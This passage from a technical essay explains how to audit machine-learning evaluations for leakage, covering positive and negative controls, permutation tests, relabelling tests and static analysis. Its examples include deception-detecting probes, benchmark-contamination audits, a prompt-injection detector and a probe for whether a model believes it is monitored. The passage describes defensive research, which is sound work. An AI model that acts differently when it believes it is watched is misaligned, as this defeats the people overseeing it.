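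Korkmaz's case study shows why the two pipelines should differ only in the leak. It predicts three-year survival from gene activity in 2,015 ovarian cancer samples from 14 studies. The guarded pipeline scored 0.610 and the leaky one 0.810. However, the guarded pipeline also used only 100 genes per fold and held out whole studies, while the leaky one used all 2,000 genes and mixed the studies. When Korkmaz changed these things one at a time, dropping the gene filter added 0.072, mixing the studies added 0.035, and the planted features added 0.093, less than half of the total increase. A different order of changes could divide the total differently.

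In a separate comparison with 20 repeats on matching folds, the two pipelines scored 0.791 and 0.611. All 20 differences lay between 0.14 and 0.21, and the *p*-value was 0.0001, the lowest that 10,000 random sign flips can give. This is convincing evidence that the pipelines differ, but it can't show how much of the 0.180 gap comes from the planted features and how much from the gene filter.

### The contamination that an audit missed

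A leaky selector can fail to raise the score even when the harness is sound, if the leak takes the wrong form. Opoku and Banahene (2026) ran into this problem in *CleanScore* while testing an audit for benchmark contamination. The audit compares a language model's accuracy on published questions with its accuracy on rewritten versions, because a model that has memorized the published wording should do better on the originals.

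Researchers deliberately contaminated models to see what the audit would register. In one study, they fine-tuned a small model, StableLM-2-1.6B, on 100 questions from ARC, a multiple-choice science benchmark, and kept another 100 questions out of training for comparison. They required in advance that the leak raise accuracy on the leaked questions by at least 5 points relative to the held-out questions, but it lowered relative accuracy by 22 points.

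The training examples had listed the options and ended with a letter, such as "Answer: A." But the scoring code never shows the model a list of options. It checks which option's text the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The fine-tuning had mostly taught the model to favour the first option in the list. It now picked that option for 68% of the trained questions and 19% of questions it had never seen. The training loss had fallen from 1.01 to 0.16, so the planted leak would have looked successful without the accuracy check. Opoku and Banahene concluded that a positive control must leak the item in a form the scoring code can reward.

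They then replaced the letter with the text of the correct option. This leak raised accuracy by 49 points on the published questions and by 51 on the rewritten ones. The audit measures only the difference between these gains, which was −2 points, so it missed the contamination. The rewrites had changed the questions but kept the answer options word for word, so a model that had memorized the correct answer's text could recognise it in both versions.

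One study failed because there was no useful leak to find, and the other because the audit's comparison cancelled out a huge leak. Only a direct check that the plant worked can distinguish these failures. Opoku and Banahene also broke their own rule against running further ARC studies, and disclosed that they had. They argue that the instrument was at fault, and the scripts support this, but anyone who keeps adjusting a plant until it works should report every attempt.

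In further experiments, Opoku and Banahene also reworded the answer options, and the advantage from the leak fell to about 20 points, averaged over four training seeds. An audit built on those rewrites would have detected more than half of the leak. The same fine-tuning without the leaked questions changed the comparison by no more than 2 points, so the large effects came from the planted leak.

Contaminating four small models, with four seeds each, on the arithmetic word problems in GSM8K raised their scores by 25 points on the published wording and 19 points on paraphrases they had never seen. The audit can detect only the difference of about 6 points, so it misses an estimated 76% of the effect, with an interval from 50% to 113%.

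Opoku and Banahene also measured the audit's sensitivity by planting advantages of known size in simulated results. With 200 arithmetic problems, a simple confidence interval detected a 10-point advantage in 96% of audits. Their stricter rule for claiming contamination also allows for ordinary differences in difficulty between originals and rewrites. It detected a 10-point advantage in 5% of audits and a 20-point advantage in 58%. Under that rule, a visible gap of 6 points would almost always go unreported.

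In detector selection, it is also easy to plant a leak that can't raise the score. Suppose the leaky selector uses the test labels to choose the alarm threshold, and the harness reports only the AUROC. The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it stays the same however many labels the selector reads. The auditor should either plant the leak in a choice that affects the ranking, such as the choice of layer, or have the harness report the catch rate at a fixed false-alarm rate.

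### Whether a crude leak proves anything about subtle ones

Someone could object that giving a selector all the test labels is such a crude leak that detecting it proves very little. The leaks that matter in practice are subtler, such as a researcher's memory of a plot seen months earlier.

Pan (2026), in *Reduced latent leakage does not reliably predict lower likelihood bias*, trained a probe on a network's internal representation to identify which of five simulated conditions a particle collision came from. The probe was right 24.7% of the time, compared with 20.0% after Pan shuffled the labels. When Pan wrote the correct condition directly into the probe's input, the probe was right every time. This rules out a broken probe, but a probe that can read an explicit label could still miss a faint or complicated trace of it.

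Korkmaz's package contains a scan that examines one feature at a time and flags any that predicts the outcome too well. In simulations with no real signal, Korkmaz planted a copy of the label with added noise (standard deviation 0.3), and the scan flagged it in all 50 runs. The scan missed the copy in the ovarian cancer data, where the noise had a standard deviation of 1.0. For a 0/1 label with normal noise of standard deviation σ, the AUROC of the copy is Φ(1/(σ√2)), where Φ is the normal distribution function. The scan's threshold corresponds to an AUROC of 0.95, so it should miss any copy with σ above about 0.43.

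A second scan, which tests all the features together, did distinguish the leaky cancer data (*p* = 0.0099) from the guarded data (*p* = 0.27). The leaky data also contained two other planted features, so the noisy label copy may not explain the whole difference. In simulations with real signal, this scan also flagged clean data every time.

As the objection says, passing the crude control doesn't prove that the audit can detect subtler leaks. The control is still useful, because a harness that misses a full set of leaked labels is unlikely to detect a weaker leak. The crude leak should be tested first, since it is easy to run and missing it shows that the audit doesn't work. Smaller leaks can then show where the audit stops detecting them.

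Varying how positive controls leak matters as much as varying how strongly they leak. *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (2026) does this for trading software, where a backtest leaks if a simulated decision depends on future prices. It tests leak detectors on 33 leaking and 20 clean pipelines, built around six mechanisms that are each meant to fool a detector. Every leaking pipeline comes with a change to its input that provably changes its decision, so its label as leaking doesn't depend on any of the tools under test. Two of the tools look for changes in a pipeline's output, and neither raised a false alarm on the clean pipelines. This is a reason to trust their alarms, but it doesn't measure how many leaks they miss.

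An auditor of detectors could assemble a similar collection of leaky selectors. One could read only a leaderboard ranking of the 32 probes, another could choose only the sign of the score, and a third could keep the honest selector's layer unless its test AUROC falls below 0.60. For each selector, the auditor would record a set of labels that changes its choice. If the honest selector's layer scores 0.71, the third selector keeps it and gets the same score. Comparing scores on that test set can't expose this leak, however sensitive the harness is, so the auditor would have to change the labels and run the selector again.

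## Negative controls: runs that should find nothing

An audit also needs runs in which there is nothing to find. If a harness reports an AUROC of 0.60 for labels assigned by coin toss, some of its score on real labels may be an artefact too. Such runs usually shuffle the labels, which keeps the number of positives and negatives but breaks the link between labels and responses. But "label permutation" refers to several procedures, and some of them can't detect a selector that uses test data.

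### Which labels to shuffle and what to rerun

In the running example, an auditor can shuffle the role-play labels used for training, or shuffle the labels of the 200 test responses before or after the selection. The table gives the average AUROC over many shuffles, scored against the shuffled test labels if the test labels were shuffled and against the original ones otherwise.

| Labels shuffled | Steps rerun | Honest selector | Leaky best of 32 |
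|---|---|---|---|
| Training labels | Training, selection, scoring | 0.50 | Above 0.50, by an amount that depends on the test data |
| Test labels, before selection | Selection, scoring | 0.50 | 0.527 to 0.585 |
| Test labels, after selection | Scoring | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The range in the second row comes from the best-of-*k* formula. A useless probe's AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.041 on this test set, so the best of 32 gains 0.085 if the probes' errors are independent and 0.027 if the errors have a correlation of 0.9.

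A probe trained on shuffled labels has an arbitrary direction, which may separate the true test classes by accident. For example, if deceptive responses tend to be longer than honest ones, their activations may differ along many directions, including this one. If the average scores of the two classes are one within-class standard deviation apart, the AUROC is about 0.76. Each shuffled labelling is as likely as its reverse, which would flip the direction and give an AUROC of 0.24. Across shuffles, the AUROC therefore averages 0.50 but can vary widely. A larger test set doesn't remove this variation, because it comes from differences between the probes' directions.

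Averaging a control's scores can make it look cleaner than it is. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes to recognise correct medical answers in textbook style and tested them in four writing styles. For each model and style, they scored the probes from every second layer on the test set and reported the best score. Their control probes, trained on shuffled labels, averaged 0.488 over all layers. They take this as confirmation that the real probes respond to correctness.

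The headline scores come from the best layer, while the control averages all of them, so the two aren't directly comparable. One of their models, Llama-3-8B, has 32 layers and therefore 16 probes. On a test set of 200 responses, the best of 16 useless probes would score about 0.52 on average if their errors had a correlation of 0.9, and 0.57 if their errors were independent. The best of 16 probes trained on shuffled labels could score higher still, because differences in the probes' directions would spread their scores further.

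The real probes scored between 0.733 and 0.802 on textbook statements, so they almost certainly detect something. But the control is not enough to confirm smaller effects that depend on the choice of layer. For example, the average drop from textbook style to the other styles ranged from 0.080 to 0.160 across three rules for choosing the layer.

### Shuffling the test labels before selection

To check whether test labels leak into selection, the auditor shuffles them, gives the selector the same access to them as before, and scores its choice against the shuffled labels. One shuffle isn't enough, because even a selector with no leak will score above 0.54 about one time in six. Over 100 shuffles, the average score has a standard error of about 0.004, so a leaky selector's average of 0.527 would be clearly above chance.

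This control can also expose peeking that real labels don't trigger. The selector described earlier drops the honest rule's layer only if that layer's test AUROC falls below 0.60. Suppose it then takes the layer with the best test score. With shuffled labels, the honest layer falls below 0.60 in over 99% of runs, so the selector chooses by test score almost every time and its average AUROC rises above 0.50. If it switched to a fixed second layer instead, the average would stay near 0.50 and the control would not reveal the leak.

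The control detects only the gain that comes from luck, because shuffling makes every candidate useless and no layer can suit the test domain better than another. In the earlier model of 32 unequal probes, a full peek gained 0.067, of which 0.058 came from layers that really did suit the domain. The excess of 0.027 in the shuffled run therefore doesn't measure how much peeking inflated the published score. A selector that peeks at one half of the test domain and is scored on the other half averages 0.50 under shuffled labels, so the control misses it even though its choice depends on test labels.

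### Shuffling labels against finished predictions

The label-shuffling control that needs the least compute keeps the chosen detector and its predictions fixed and shuffles only the labels used for scoring. It can't reveal leaky selection. When a random shuffle gives two responses different labels, either one is equally likely to be the positive, so the average AUROC over all shuffles is exactly 0.5 for any fixed set of scores. This holds whether a leak-free rule chose the detector, a researcher picked it from a thousand candidates by test score, or the detector memorized the test set.

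Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *GATE AI*, use this version to check a commercial detector of prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text to hijack a language model. In cross-validation on 12,111 samples from 16 public benchmarks, the detector's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was about 98.6% in every fold. They report that the same predictions, scored against shuffled labels, had an AUROC of 0.5146 and an F1 of 84.44%. They conclude that the detector doesn't exploit "row-identity leakage", meaning that it hasn't memorized which rows are attacks, but a detector that had memorized every row would pass the same check.

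The shuffled-label results also don't fit the procedure the paper describes. The paper reports that flagging every sample would give an F1 of 84.44%, which implies that about 73% of the samples are attacks. A detector with an F1 of 98.6% must flag a similar share, so its predictions should get an F1 of about 73% against shuffled labels. The reported F1 is instead what a detector that flags everything would get. It might come from a detector retrained on shuffled labels, which could learn only that most samples are positive. With these class sizes, the AUROC is also about 2.5 standard errors above the 0.5 expected by chance.

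The report may also have a selection leak that the check can't detect. Goehausen and Sousa describe searching the out-of-fold predictions for the threshold with the best F1 at no more than 1% false alarms, then using that threshold for the headline results. Elsewhere they write that the threshold came from separate validation data. If the first description is right, the test labels helped to set the threshold. Fitting one threshold to 12,111 samples probably inflates the results very little, but the shuffled score would look the same even if it inflated them a lot. They mention a variant that retrains the whole pipeline on shuffled labels, but it isn't part of their routine check.

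A related mistake is to treat a significant permutation test as evidence of leakage. Korkmaz fixed each model's predictions, shuffled the outcomes, and measured how often the shuffled score was at least as high as the real one. In simulations with real signal and no leak, the test was significant in 84.2% of runs, because good predictions are related to the outcomes with or without a leak. In the ovarian cancer study, the guarded and leaky pipelines both had a *p*-value of 0.002, the lowest that 500 shuffles can give.

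### Repeating every step that used the labels

A permutation test relies on symmetry. If the labels are unrelated to the responses, the shuffled labels π(*Y*) are as likely as the original labels *Y*, and any score computed from them in the same way has the same distribution. Let *S*(*Y*) be the candidate that the selector chooses with labels *Y*, and let *A*(*c*, *Y*) be the AUROC of candidate *c*. The published score is *A*(*S*(*Y*), *Y*), so the matching null score is

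*A*(*S*(π(*Y*)), π(*Y*)).

The version that needs less compute calculates *A*(*S*(*Y*), π(*Y*)) instead. It selects with the original labels and scores with the shuffled ones, which removes the link between selection and scoring that could have inflated the result. The null run must therefore repeat every step that used the labels, including selection.

*Model validation in machine learning*, a guide for biomedical and applied research (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), lists choosing features before cross-validation among the common sources of severe optimism. Suppose a study has 60 patients, 30 of them randomly labelled "sick", and 4,000 measurements of pure noise for each patient. A researcher uses all 60 labels to find the 20 measurements that differ most between the groups, then cross-validates a classifier on those 20.

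The chosen measurements differ between the groups by about 0.8 standard deviations on average, by chance. If a classifier adds up 20 independent measurements of this kind, each with the appropriate sign, the groups' average total scores differ by about 0.8 × √20 = 3.6 standard deviations. The classifier's true accuracy is 50%, but it gets about 96% of the held-out patients right, or 58 of 60, because data from those patients had also been used to choose the measurements.

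If an auditor shuffles the labels but keeps the 20 measurements already chosen and repeats only the cross-validation, accuracy falls to about 50% and the audit misses the leak. If the auditor also chooses the measurements again using the shuffled labels, accuracy returns to about 96%, which reveals the leak. Choosing the measurements separately within each training fold would bring accuracy on the shuffled labels down to about 50%.

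The same rule gives a fair test for a detector chosen by its test score. For each shuffle of the test labels, the auditor scores all 32 probes and records the highest AUROC. If *B* shuffles give the values *T*<sub>1</sub> to *T*<sub>B</sub> and the real labels give *T*, the *p*-value is

(1 + the number of shuffles with *T*<sub>b</sub> ≥ *T*) / (1 + *B*).

A single useless probe scores above 0.567 in 5% of cases. The best of 32 useless probes scores above that value in about 15% of cases if their errors have a correlation of 0.9, and in 81% if their errors are independent. The correct 5% cutoff for the best of 32 is about 0.592 with the correlated errors and 0.621 with independent ones. The auditor doesn't need to know the correlation, because scoring all 32 probes against the same shuffled labels preserves it.

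This test shows only whether the best probe beats chance. A probe with a true AUROC of 0.70 and a published score of 0.77 would pass easily, even though the published score is too high.

### A maximum over layers

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) applies this idea to test whether a language model has trained on a benchmark. Braun trains a probe at every layer to distinguish the benchmark's questions from similar questions that the model is believed not to have seen. Since the two sets may also differ as text, Braun trains a second classifier to separate them using features such as character sequences and length. The basic test has four steps.

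1. At each layer, subtract the text classifier's accuracy from the probe's.
2. Record the largest difference across the layers.
3. Shuffle the labels that mark which set each question belongs to, refit the probes and the text classifier, and record the largest difference again.
4. Repeat the third step many times and compute the *p*-value as above.

Braun avoids refitting every probe for every shuffle by using ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights. Its out-of-fold predictions equal a fixed matrix multiplied by the list of labels, so the same matrix can be reused for every shuffle. With 1,000 questions per set, the matrix takes 6.51 seconds to build. After that, 2,000 shuffles take 2.4 seconds, compared with an estimated 1.9 hours of refitting. The shortcut is exact only if the penalty stays the same. Braun chooses the penalty using labels from the training folds,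 so an exact null run would choose it again after each shuffle.

Braun's other reason for rejecting this statistic is that it can indicate memorization where there is none. In simulations where the two sets differed as text but the model had memorized neither, the test was positive for memorization in 3% of runs when the text classifier had 96 features, 53% with 400 and 98.8% with 1,200. Larger feature sets made the text classifier less accurate, which increased the probe's apparent advantage. Shuffling couldn't correct for this because it also removed the difference between the texts. The maximum-over-layers null accounts for the search over layers but can't separate memorization from other differences between the sets.

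The replacement test measures how the probe's accuracy changes with depth. It takes a weighted sum of the accuracy at each layer, with weights that add up to zero, so the text classifier's score cancels out. Accuracy can also change with depth for reasons unrelated to memorization. To correct for this, Braun splits the unseen questions into two groups that differ in surface features, computes the same sum for them, and subtracts it. In simulations, the corrected test raised false alarms in 3% to 8% of runs, compared with up to 72% for the uncorrected test.

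On real models, this correction was noisy. When Braun re-estimated it with different random splits, its standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the null distribution. One result's *p*-value rose from 0.0075 with the correction held fixed to 0.0745 once its variation was included. A null run therefore has to account for selection and for any correction estimated from the data.

Holding a fitted model fixed can distort the null distribution even without any selection. When Braun also resampled the questions without refitting the probe, up to 8.7% of runs gave false alarms at a nominal 5% rate. Shuffling with refitting was somewhat conservative, with false alarms in 2.0% to 2.5% of runs.

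Korkmaz found a similar problem with fixed predictions. In 600 simulated datasets with no signal and no leak, the permutation test was significant in 7.8%, about three standard errors above the intended 5%. The rate rose from 6.0% with ten features to 10.5% with 100. Korkmaz attributes this to weak noise correlations that the model picks up during training, but these shouldn't raise its average score on held-out data. It seems more likely that the null distribution is too narrow because it leaves out the variation from refitting. The package refits by default, and Korkmaz states that this restores the intended rate. The simulations don't test that claim, because with refitting they would have taken more than 100 hours instead of 75 minutes.

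### Keeping groups together

Shuffling individual rows assumes that the rows are independent. Suppose the 200 test responses come from 20 scenarios with ten responses each, and every response in a scenario has the same label. A useless probe may give high scores to all ten responses in one scenario just because they mention money. If scores within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the AUROC is about 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times as large as with independent responses, so its standard deviation is about 0.096 instead of 0.041.

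An auditor who shuffles individual responses would still use the cutoff of 0.567, which a useless probe would now exceed about 24% of the time. The auditor should shuffle the labels of whole scenarios instead. Baygin and colleagues make the same point about brain recordings, where 600 short segments from 30 people are only 30 independent units if the claim is about new people. The test also loses resolution when there are few groups. Eight scenarios, four of each class, can be labelled in only 70 ways, so the *p*-value can't be lower than 1/70, or about 0.014.

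Other datasets need their labels shuffled within groups. Mishra and colleagues' dataset has one correct and one wrong answer to every question, so an auditor should randomly swap the two labels within each question. If the probe's scores depend mostly on the question, shuffling labels across questions would make the null distribution too wide and could hide a real effect.

Grouping also determines whether a null run can expose duplicates. Suppose a test prompt has a copy in the training data. If the auditor shuffles the labels row by row and retrains, the two copies get unrelated labels, so memorizing the training copy doesn't help the detector on the test copy. If both copies get the same random label, the detector can score above chance, which reveals the overlap. Goehausen and Sousa already group near-duplicates for one of their cross-validation runs and could reuse those groups for a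 retrained control.

### Data and models without the claimed signal

Shuffling removes every relation between labels and responses, while other negative controls remove only the signal that a detector is supposed to use. In simulated data, the researcher can leave that signal out. With no real signal, Korkmaz's clean pipeline had an AUROC of about 0.50. Adding a noisy copy of the outcome as a feature raised it to 0.99, and adding the average outcome of each patient or laboratory batch raised it to about 0.72. This control can't detect leaks that only pass on real signal, so it missed a leak that used future values of a biomarker, which predicted nothing in these data.

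For real data, researchers can compare a detector with simpler or untrained alternatives. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (Zare, 2026) does this for five encoders pretrained on EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. An encoder here is a neural network that converts a recording into a list of numbers, on which a small classifier can be trained. The comparison tests the claim that, through pretraining, the encoders learn features of disease that carry over to new groups of patients.

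One test used 1,187 Korean recordings from people with normal cognition, mild impairment or dementia. Simple hand-designed features scored 0.734, averaged over the three classes. The encoders scored between 0.527 and 0.677, even though Zare reported the best classifier for each. Choosing classifiers by their results could only have raised the encoders' scores, so it can't explain why they scored lower than the hand-designed features.

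If a baseline using simple features matches a detector's score, reaching that score doesn't require the sophisticated processing credited to the detector. A leaked cue such as recording length could still raise both scores. If the detector beats the baseline, its lead could come from tuning the detector on test scores while leaving the baseline untuned.

Comparing a pretrained encoder with a copy that has random weights tests whether pretraining contributes anything. In a separate experiment on the Korean data, an untrained copy of REVE, the largest encoder, scored 0.667 and the pretrained version scored 0.570. On seizure detection in 23 children, the pretrained version scored 0.793 and the untrained copy 0.691. A model using simple features scored 0.739 on the same task, and the 95% confidence interval for pretrained REVE's lead over it ran from −0.004 to 0.112. Zare had normalized each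 recording segment, so the simple model could not use amplitude, even though seizures can produce very large signals.

An auditor could check the 32 layer probes by training probes on an untrained copy of the language model and running the same selector on them. Unlike the score of one randomly chosen layer, the best score from these control probes would include the luck of choosing among 32 layers. But an untrained model may have little real variation between layers, so this baseline can miss the gain from choosing a layer that suits the test domain.

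Zare also trained classifiers to predict which dataset a recording came from. Their AUROC was 1.000 for every encoder, even after Zare reduced the encoder's output to 50 dimensions. With shuffled dataset labels, the average AUROCs were between 0.488 and 0.506, so the perfect score wasn't due to the classifiers' flexibility. The control doesn't show why the datasets differ, since equipment, processing and patients all changed together.

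When pooled datasets differ in class balance, a detector can score highly just by recognising which dataset a response came from. Suppose two equally large sets contain 90% and 10% deceptive responses. A probe that recognises only the dataset would have an AUROC of 0.90 on the pooled data. A dataset-identity test shows that this shortcut is available, but not that the detector uses it. Scoring the detector separately within each dataset would remove the shortcut.

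### Deleting one prompt tag

A researcher who suspects that a detector relies on a particular cue can delete the cue and leave the rest of the input intact. One developer trained a probe to detect whether a language model believes it is being monitored. The prompts signaled monitoring with a tag stating that the user was on the free tier, whose conversations could be used for training. The probe separated monitored from unmonitored prompts with an AUROC of 1.00, which fell to 0.50 when the developer deleted the tag.

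Deleting any text changes the activations, so the developer also deleted a random span of the same length. The AUROC then fell only to 0.88. Most of the loss was therefore specific to the tag, although the probe was also somewhat sensitive to other deletions.

The result doesn't establish the developer's conclusion that the probe was responding only to the tag, though the developer may be right. The tag was also the model's evidence that it was being monitored, so deleting it would remove that belief, and a probe that detected the belief would fall to 0.50 as well. To separate the two explanations, the developer could convey the same information in different words, or keep the tag and state elsewhere in the prompt that it has no bearing on monitoring.

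Deleting a suspected cue can show that a detector depends on that cue, but this test misses any cue that nobody thought to delete. It also can't detect selection leakage. The AUROC could still have fallen to 0.50 if the developer had chosen the probe's layer by its test score.

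## Testing whether the selector can read the test labels

A selector that uses the test labels can still choose the same layer as one that doesn't, so comparing their scores can't rule out leakage. In an example from *foldguard* (2026), a small Python package for finding evaluation leaks, a script keeps the training checkpoint with the best test score. In four of ten runs, this gained 0.000 over selecting on validation data, because both methods chose the same checkpoint. A more direct test is to change the test labels and see whether the selector's choice changes.

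### Changing the labels and rerunning the selector

In the running example, the auditor can test the selector in five steps.

1. Fix all the random seeds and run the whole pipeline twice with the real labels, stopping when the selector returns its choice. Both runs should give the same result.
2. Replace the labels of the 200 test responses with random ones everywhere the harness stores them, and delete any saved test scores.
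3. Run the pipeline again. The layer, the probe's weights, the direction of its score and the alarm threshold should all match the first runs exactly.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with several other sets of labels.
5. Do the same with a selector that is leaky on purpose, such as one that takes the layer with the best test AUROC. This selector must fail.

A negative control with shuffled labels checks for a raised score. In this test, the auditor compares the selector's choices directly, so the test can catch a leak that doesn't raise the score. The comparison also helps locate the leak. If the selector returns layer 12 both times but the weights differ, the test labels influenced training. If only the threshold differs, they influenced calibration.

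Reruns can differ even when the labels stay the same. In *Amplitude-Only FFN Intervention for Tool-Structured LLM Inference*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a language model twice on the same 128 inputs, with settings meant to give identical outputs, but only 122 of the predictions agreed. After they disabled one GPU routine for computing attention, all 128 agreed. An auditor who didn't first compare reruns with unchanged labels could mistake such noise for a leak. Saving the activations once and training every probe on the saved copy avoids this problem.

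The deliberately leaky selector shows whether the new labels reach the code. Suppose the harness saved all 32 test AUROCs before the labels were changed, and selectors read them from that file. Changing the labels doesn't change the file, so even the leaky selector returns the same layer and passes. The auditor then knows that passing this test doesn't show that a selector is free of leakage. The original labels can also survive in folder names, or in the row order if all the honest responses come first.

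### Which labels to try

Some leaks are much easier to catch with random labels than others. If each layer is equally likely to score highest under random labels, a selector that picks the best of 32 test scores has a 1 in 32 chance of returning its original layer. A selector that uses the labels only to choose the sign of the score returns its original sign about half the time. With ten sets of random labels, the chance that this second selector passes by returning the same sign every time falls to about 1 in 1,000.

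A researcher's script might switch away from layer 12 only if that layer's test AUROC falls below 0.40. Random labels would trigger this rule less than 1% of the time, but reversing all the real labels would trigger it because an AUROC of 0.71 would become 0.29. The auditor can also give any layer a perfect test AUROC by labelling the 100 responses that layer scores highest as deceptive and the rest as honest. A selector that picks layers with high test scores should then switch to that layer.

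The test should also vary the number of deceptive labels. A script might set the threshold so that the number of alarms equals the number of deceptive responses. Shuffling the labels doesn't change that number, so the script would pass a test that only shuffles them.

The test can fail even when information about the labels didn't improve the choice. For example, a script that splits the test set by class may draw a different number of random values when the class sizes change, which alters a later training step. Giving each step its own seed prevents such false alarms.

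### What a pass shows

If the unchanged reruns matched but the choice changes when the labels do, the auditor has found two sets of labels that lead to different choices, which is a leak under the relabelling definition. An unchanged choice is weaker evidence, because 200 responses can be labelled in 2<sup>200</sup> ways and the auditor has tried only a few. If the auditor deletes the labels and the pipeline still finishes and returns the same detector, the labels did not affect the choice in that run. Many scripts load all their data at the start and would crash without a label file, so random labels are often easier to use.

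Neither version covers choices made before the run. If a researcher looked at the test scores last month and then wrote "layer = 12" into the script, the script will pass with any labels. The same is true of the range of layers, the regularization strength and the selection rule, including anything copied from an earlier paper. An auditor can't repeat these decisions with different labels, and so needs a record of who saw what, and when.

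### Changing the test inputs

The auditor can repeat the test with the real labels but different test inputs, such as responses from an unrelated dataset. If the selector's choice changes, the pipeline uses unlabelled test data, perhaps to fit the scaler or adapt to the test domain. The researcher should disclose this, although it isn't selection leakage.

*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) applied both kinds of change to a detector of hallucinations, which are false answers that a language model presents as fact. The detector works on diffusion language models, which start from a masked answer and fill it in over many steps (128 in this paper). It computes 36 features at each of 31 checkpoints, so it can flag a hallucination before the answer is finished.

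The researchers first corrupted the field that holds the correct answer and recomputed the features, and the largest difference was 0.0. They then replaced every generation step after a checkpoint with noise and recomputed that checkpoint's features. The largest difference was again 0.0 at all 31 checkpoints. The features therefore showed no dependence on the correct answer or on later steps. An exact zero is much more informative here than a near-chance score, because even a small leak would change some feature values.

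These tests check only the detector's features. Darshan and colleagues also set an alarm threshold that keeps false alarms at or below 30%, and unchanged features don't show which labels influenced that threshold. They evaluate the detector by cross-validation, so every label is used for training in some folds. An auditor testing the threshold would therefore have to change only the labels in one held-out fold, rerun the pipeline for that fold, and compare the weights and threshold with the originals. The auditor would then repeat this for the other folds.

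### Sealed labels and access logs

A researcher can prevent most of these leaks by never having the labels. In the running example, a colleague could keep the 200 test labels on a separate machine. The researcher sends the colleague the finished detector, including its layer, weights, sign and threshold. The colleague records a hash of the file, scores the detector once and returns the result. Anyone with the file can later compare it against the hash to check that nobody changed the detector after seeing the score.

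An access log records every time a person or program reads the test labels or requests a test score. If the log is complete and its first entry is dated after the recorded choice, the choice didn't depend on those labels. If the log shows 32 requests before the choice, the researcher may have chosen from roughly 32 candidates, and readers can estimate how much luck could have raised the selected score.

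Sealing works poorly for published datasets, because anyone may already have a copy and access logs don't record when copies are read. Hiding the labels doesn't help much if a reader can recognise the lies from the text. A sealed test therefore needs fresh responses, and ideally the researcher shouldn't see the responses or their labels. This takes more work than reusing a public benchmark, but 100 responses per class may be enough to check a large claimed improvement.

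### Selection nested inside the training domains

Researchers often have only a few domains and want to test on each one. Nested selection lets them do this without using the test domain to select a detector. Suppose there are four unrelated families of deception data, A to D. To test on D, the researcher chooses a layer by leave-one-domain-out validation on A, B and C, retrains that layer's probe on all three, and scores it once on D. The researcher then repeats the procedure with A, B and C each in turn as the test domain.

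Selection takes 4 × 3 × 32 = 384 probes, and the final scores take four more. The four tests may use different layers, so their average describes the selection procedure rather than any single detector. The label-replacement test still works, but the auditor should check only the choice made for the family whose labels changed. The other three choices may legitimately change, because they use that family for training.

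In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used nested cross-validation to check whether tuning had inflated their results. They trained probes to recognise correct answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which target common misconceptions. One of their methods first reduces the activations to a few dimensions that vary with the labels. In the nested version, they used three inner folds to choose the number of dimensions from ten options and five outer folds to measure the AUROC. They compared the results with those from ordinary cross-validation using eight dimensions. The last column comes from another comparison in the paper, where the scores for eight dimensions are the same.

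| Model | Nested choice | Fixed at eight | Fixed at five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 0.905 | 0.910 | 0.916 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.788 | 0.761 | 0.786 |

Cho and colleagues conclude from the first two columns that their tuning doesn't inflate the scores. But a run with a fixed setting does no tuning, so the conclusion depends on when they chose eight dimensions. If they chose eight before seeing any TruthfulQA results, selection didn't raise the fixed scores, and the comparison shows only whether tuning beats eight dimensions. If they chose it after trying several numbers on the same questions, the fixed scores may be partly due to luck, but the comparison can't separate that luck from the effect of tuning.

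The last column suggests that they didn't choose eight dimensions for the score, because five scored higher on both models and on eight of the nine models in that comparison. A better check for selection gain is to subtract the nested score from the best fixed score. This gives 0.011 for Qwen2-7B and −0.002 for GPT-2-Large, both well below the 0.04 to 0.05 variation between folds. The number of dimensions therefore probably made little difference.

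The paper is less clear about how the layer was chosen. Its main results use the best layer of each model. The main text says the inner folds were used to choose both layer and dimension, but the appendix lists only dimensions as searched. If the researchers picked the layer by its score on the outer folds, luck added at most about 0.012 to the AUROC for Qwen2-7B (28 layers, AUROC 0.94), according to the best-of-*k* formula. Even a gain that large wouldn't change the paper's main findings.

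This nested procedure also uses only TruthfulQA, so it doesn't measure performance on unfamiliar data. Probes trained on TruthfulQA alone averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other question sets. Estimating performance on unfamiliar data requires outer folds that leave out whole datasets.

### Finding leaks in the code

Static analysis programs can also check code for leaks without running it. Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022), in *Data Leakage in Notebooks*, developed an early version for the notebooks in which data scientists write and run code. Urban, Subotić and Drobnjaković (2025), in *Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation Against Data Leakage in Machine Learning*, instead aimed to prove that a notebook has no leak of a certain kind.

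Their definition of a leak resembles the label-replacement test. Changing one input row may change the training data or the test data, but if it changes both, there is a leak. For example, suppose the values are 3, 9, 9, 9, with the first two used for training and the last two for testing. Rescaling all four to run from 0 to 1 before the split gives 0, 1 for training and 1, 1 for testing. If the first value changes to 9, all four values are equal and rescaling turns them all into 0. Changing one training row has changed both the training data and the test data, so there is a leak. Rescaling each half separately after the split would have prevented it.

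The analysis tracks which input rows each table in the notebook depends on, and raises an alarm if the training and test data share a source. It covers all possible values of the data, whereas a rerun tests only the values the auditor tries. On 2,111 notebooks from the competition site Kaggle, it found 25 real leaks, and 93% of its alarms were correct, which implies about two false alarms.

Urban and colleagues cover only contamination between training and test data. A notebook could split its data perfectly, train 32 probes and keep the one with the best test score. The training and test data would still be independent, so the notebook would meet their definition despite the selection leak.

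*foldguard* looks for this kind of leak while the code runs. It marks the test data and reports any line where marked data affect a fit, a branch in the code or a choice between candidates. In the developer's own trial on 23 leaky pipelines, it flagged the right line in 15. Some common operations remove the mark, and the code does not record that someone picked a threshold by looking at a plot. The documentation warns that a run with no flagged lines does not prove that the protocol is free of leaks.

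### Changing the test scores of an AI scientist

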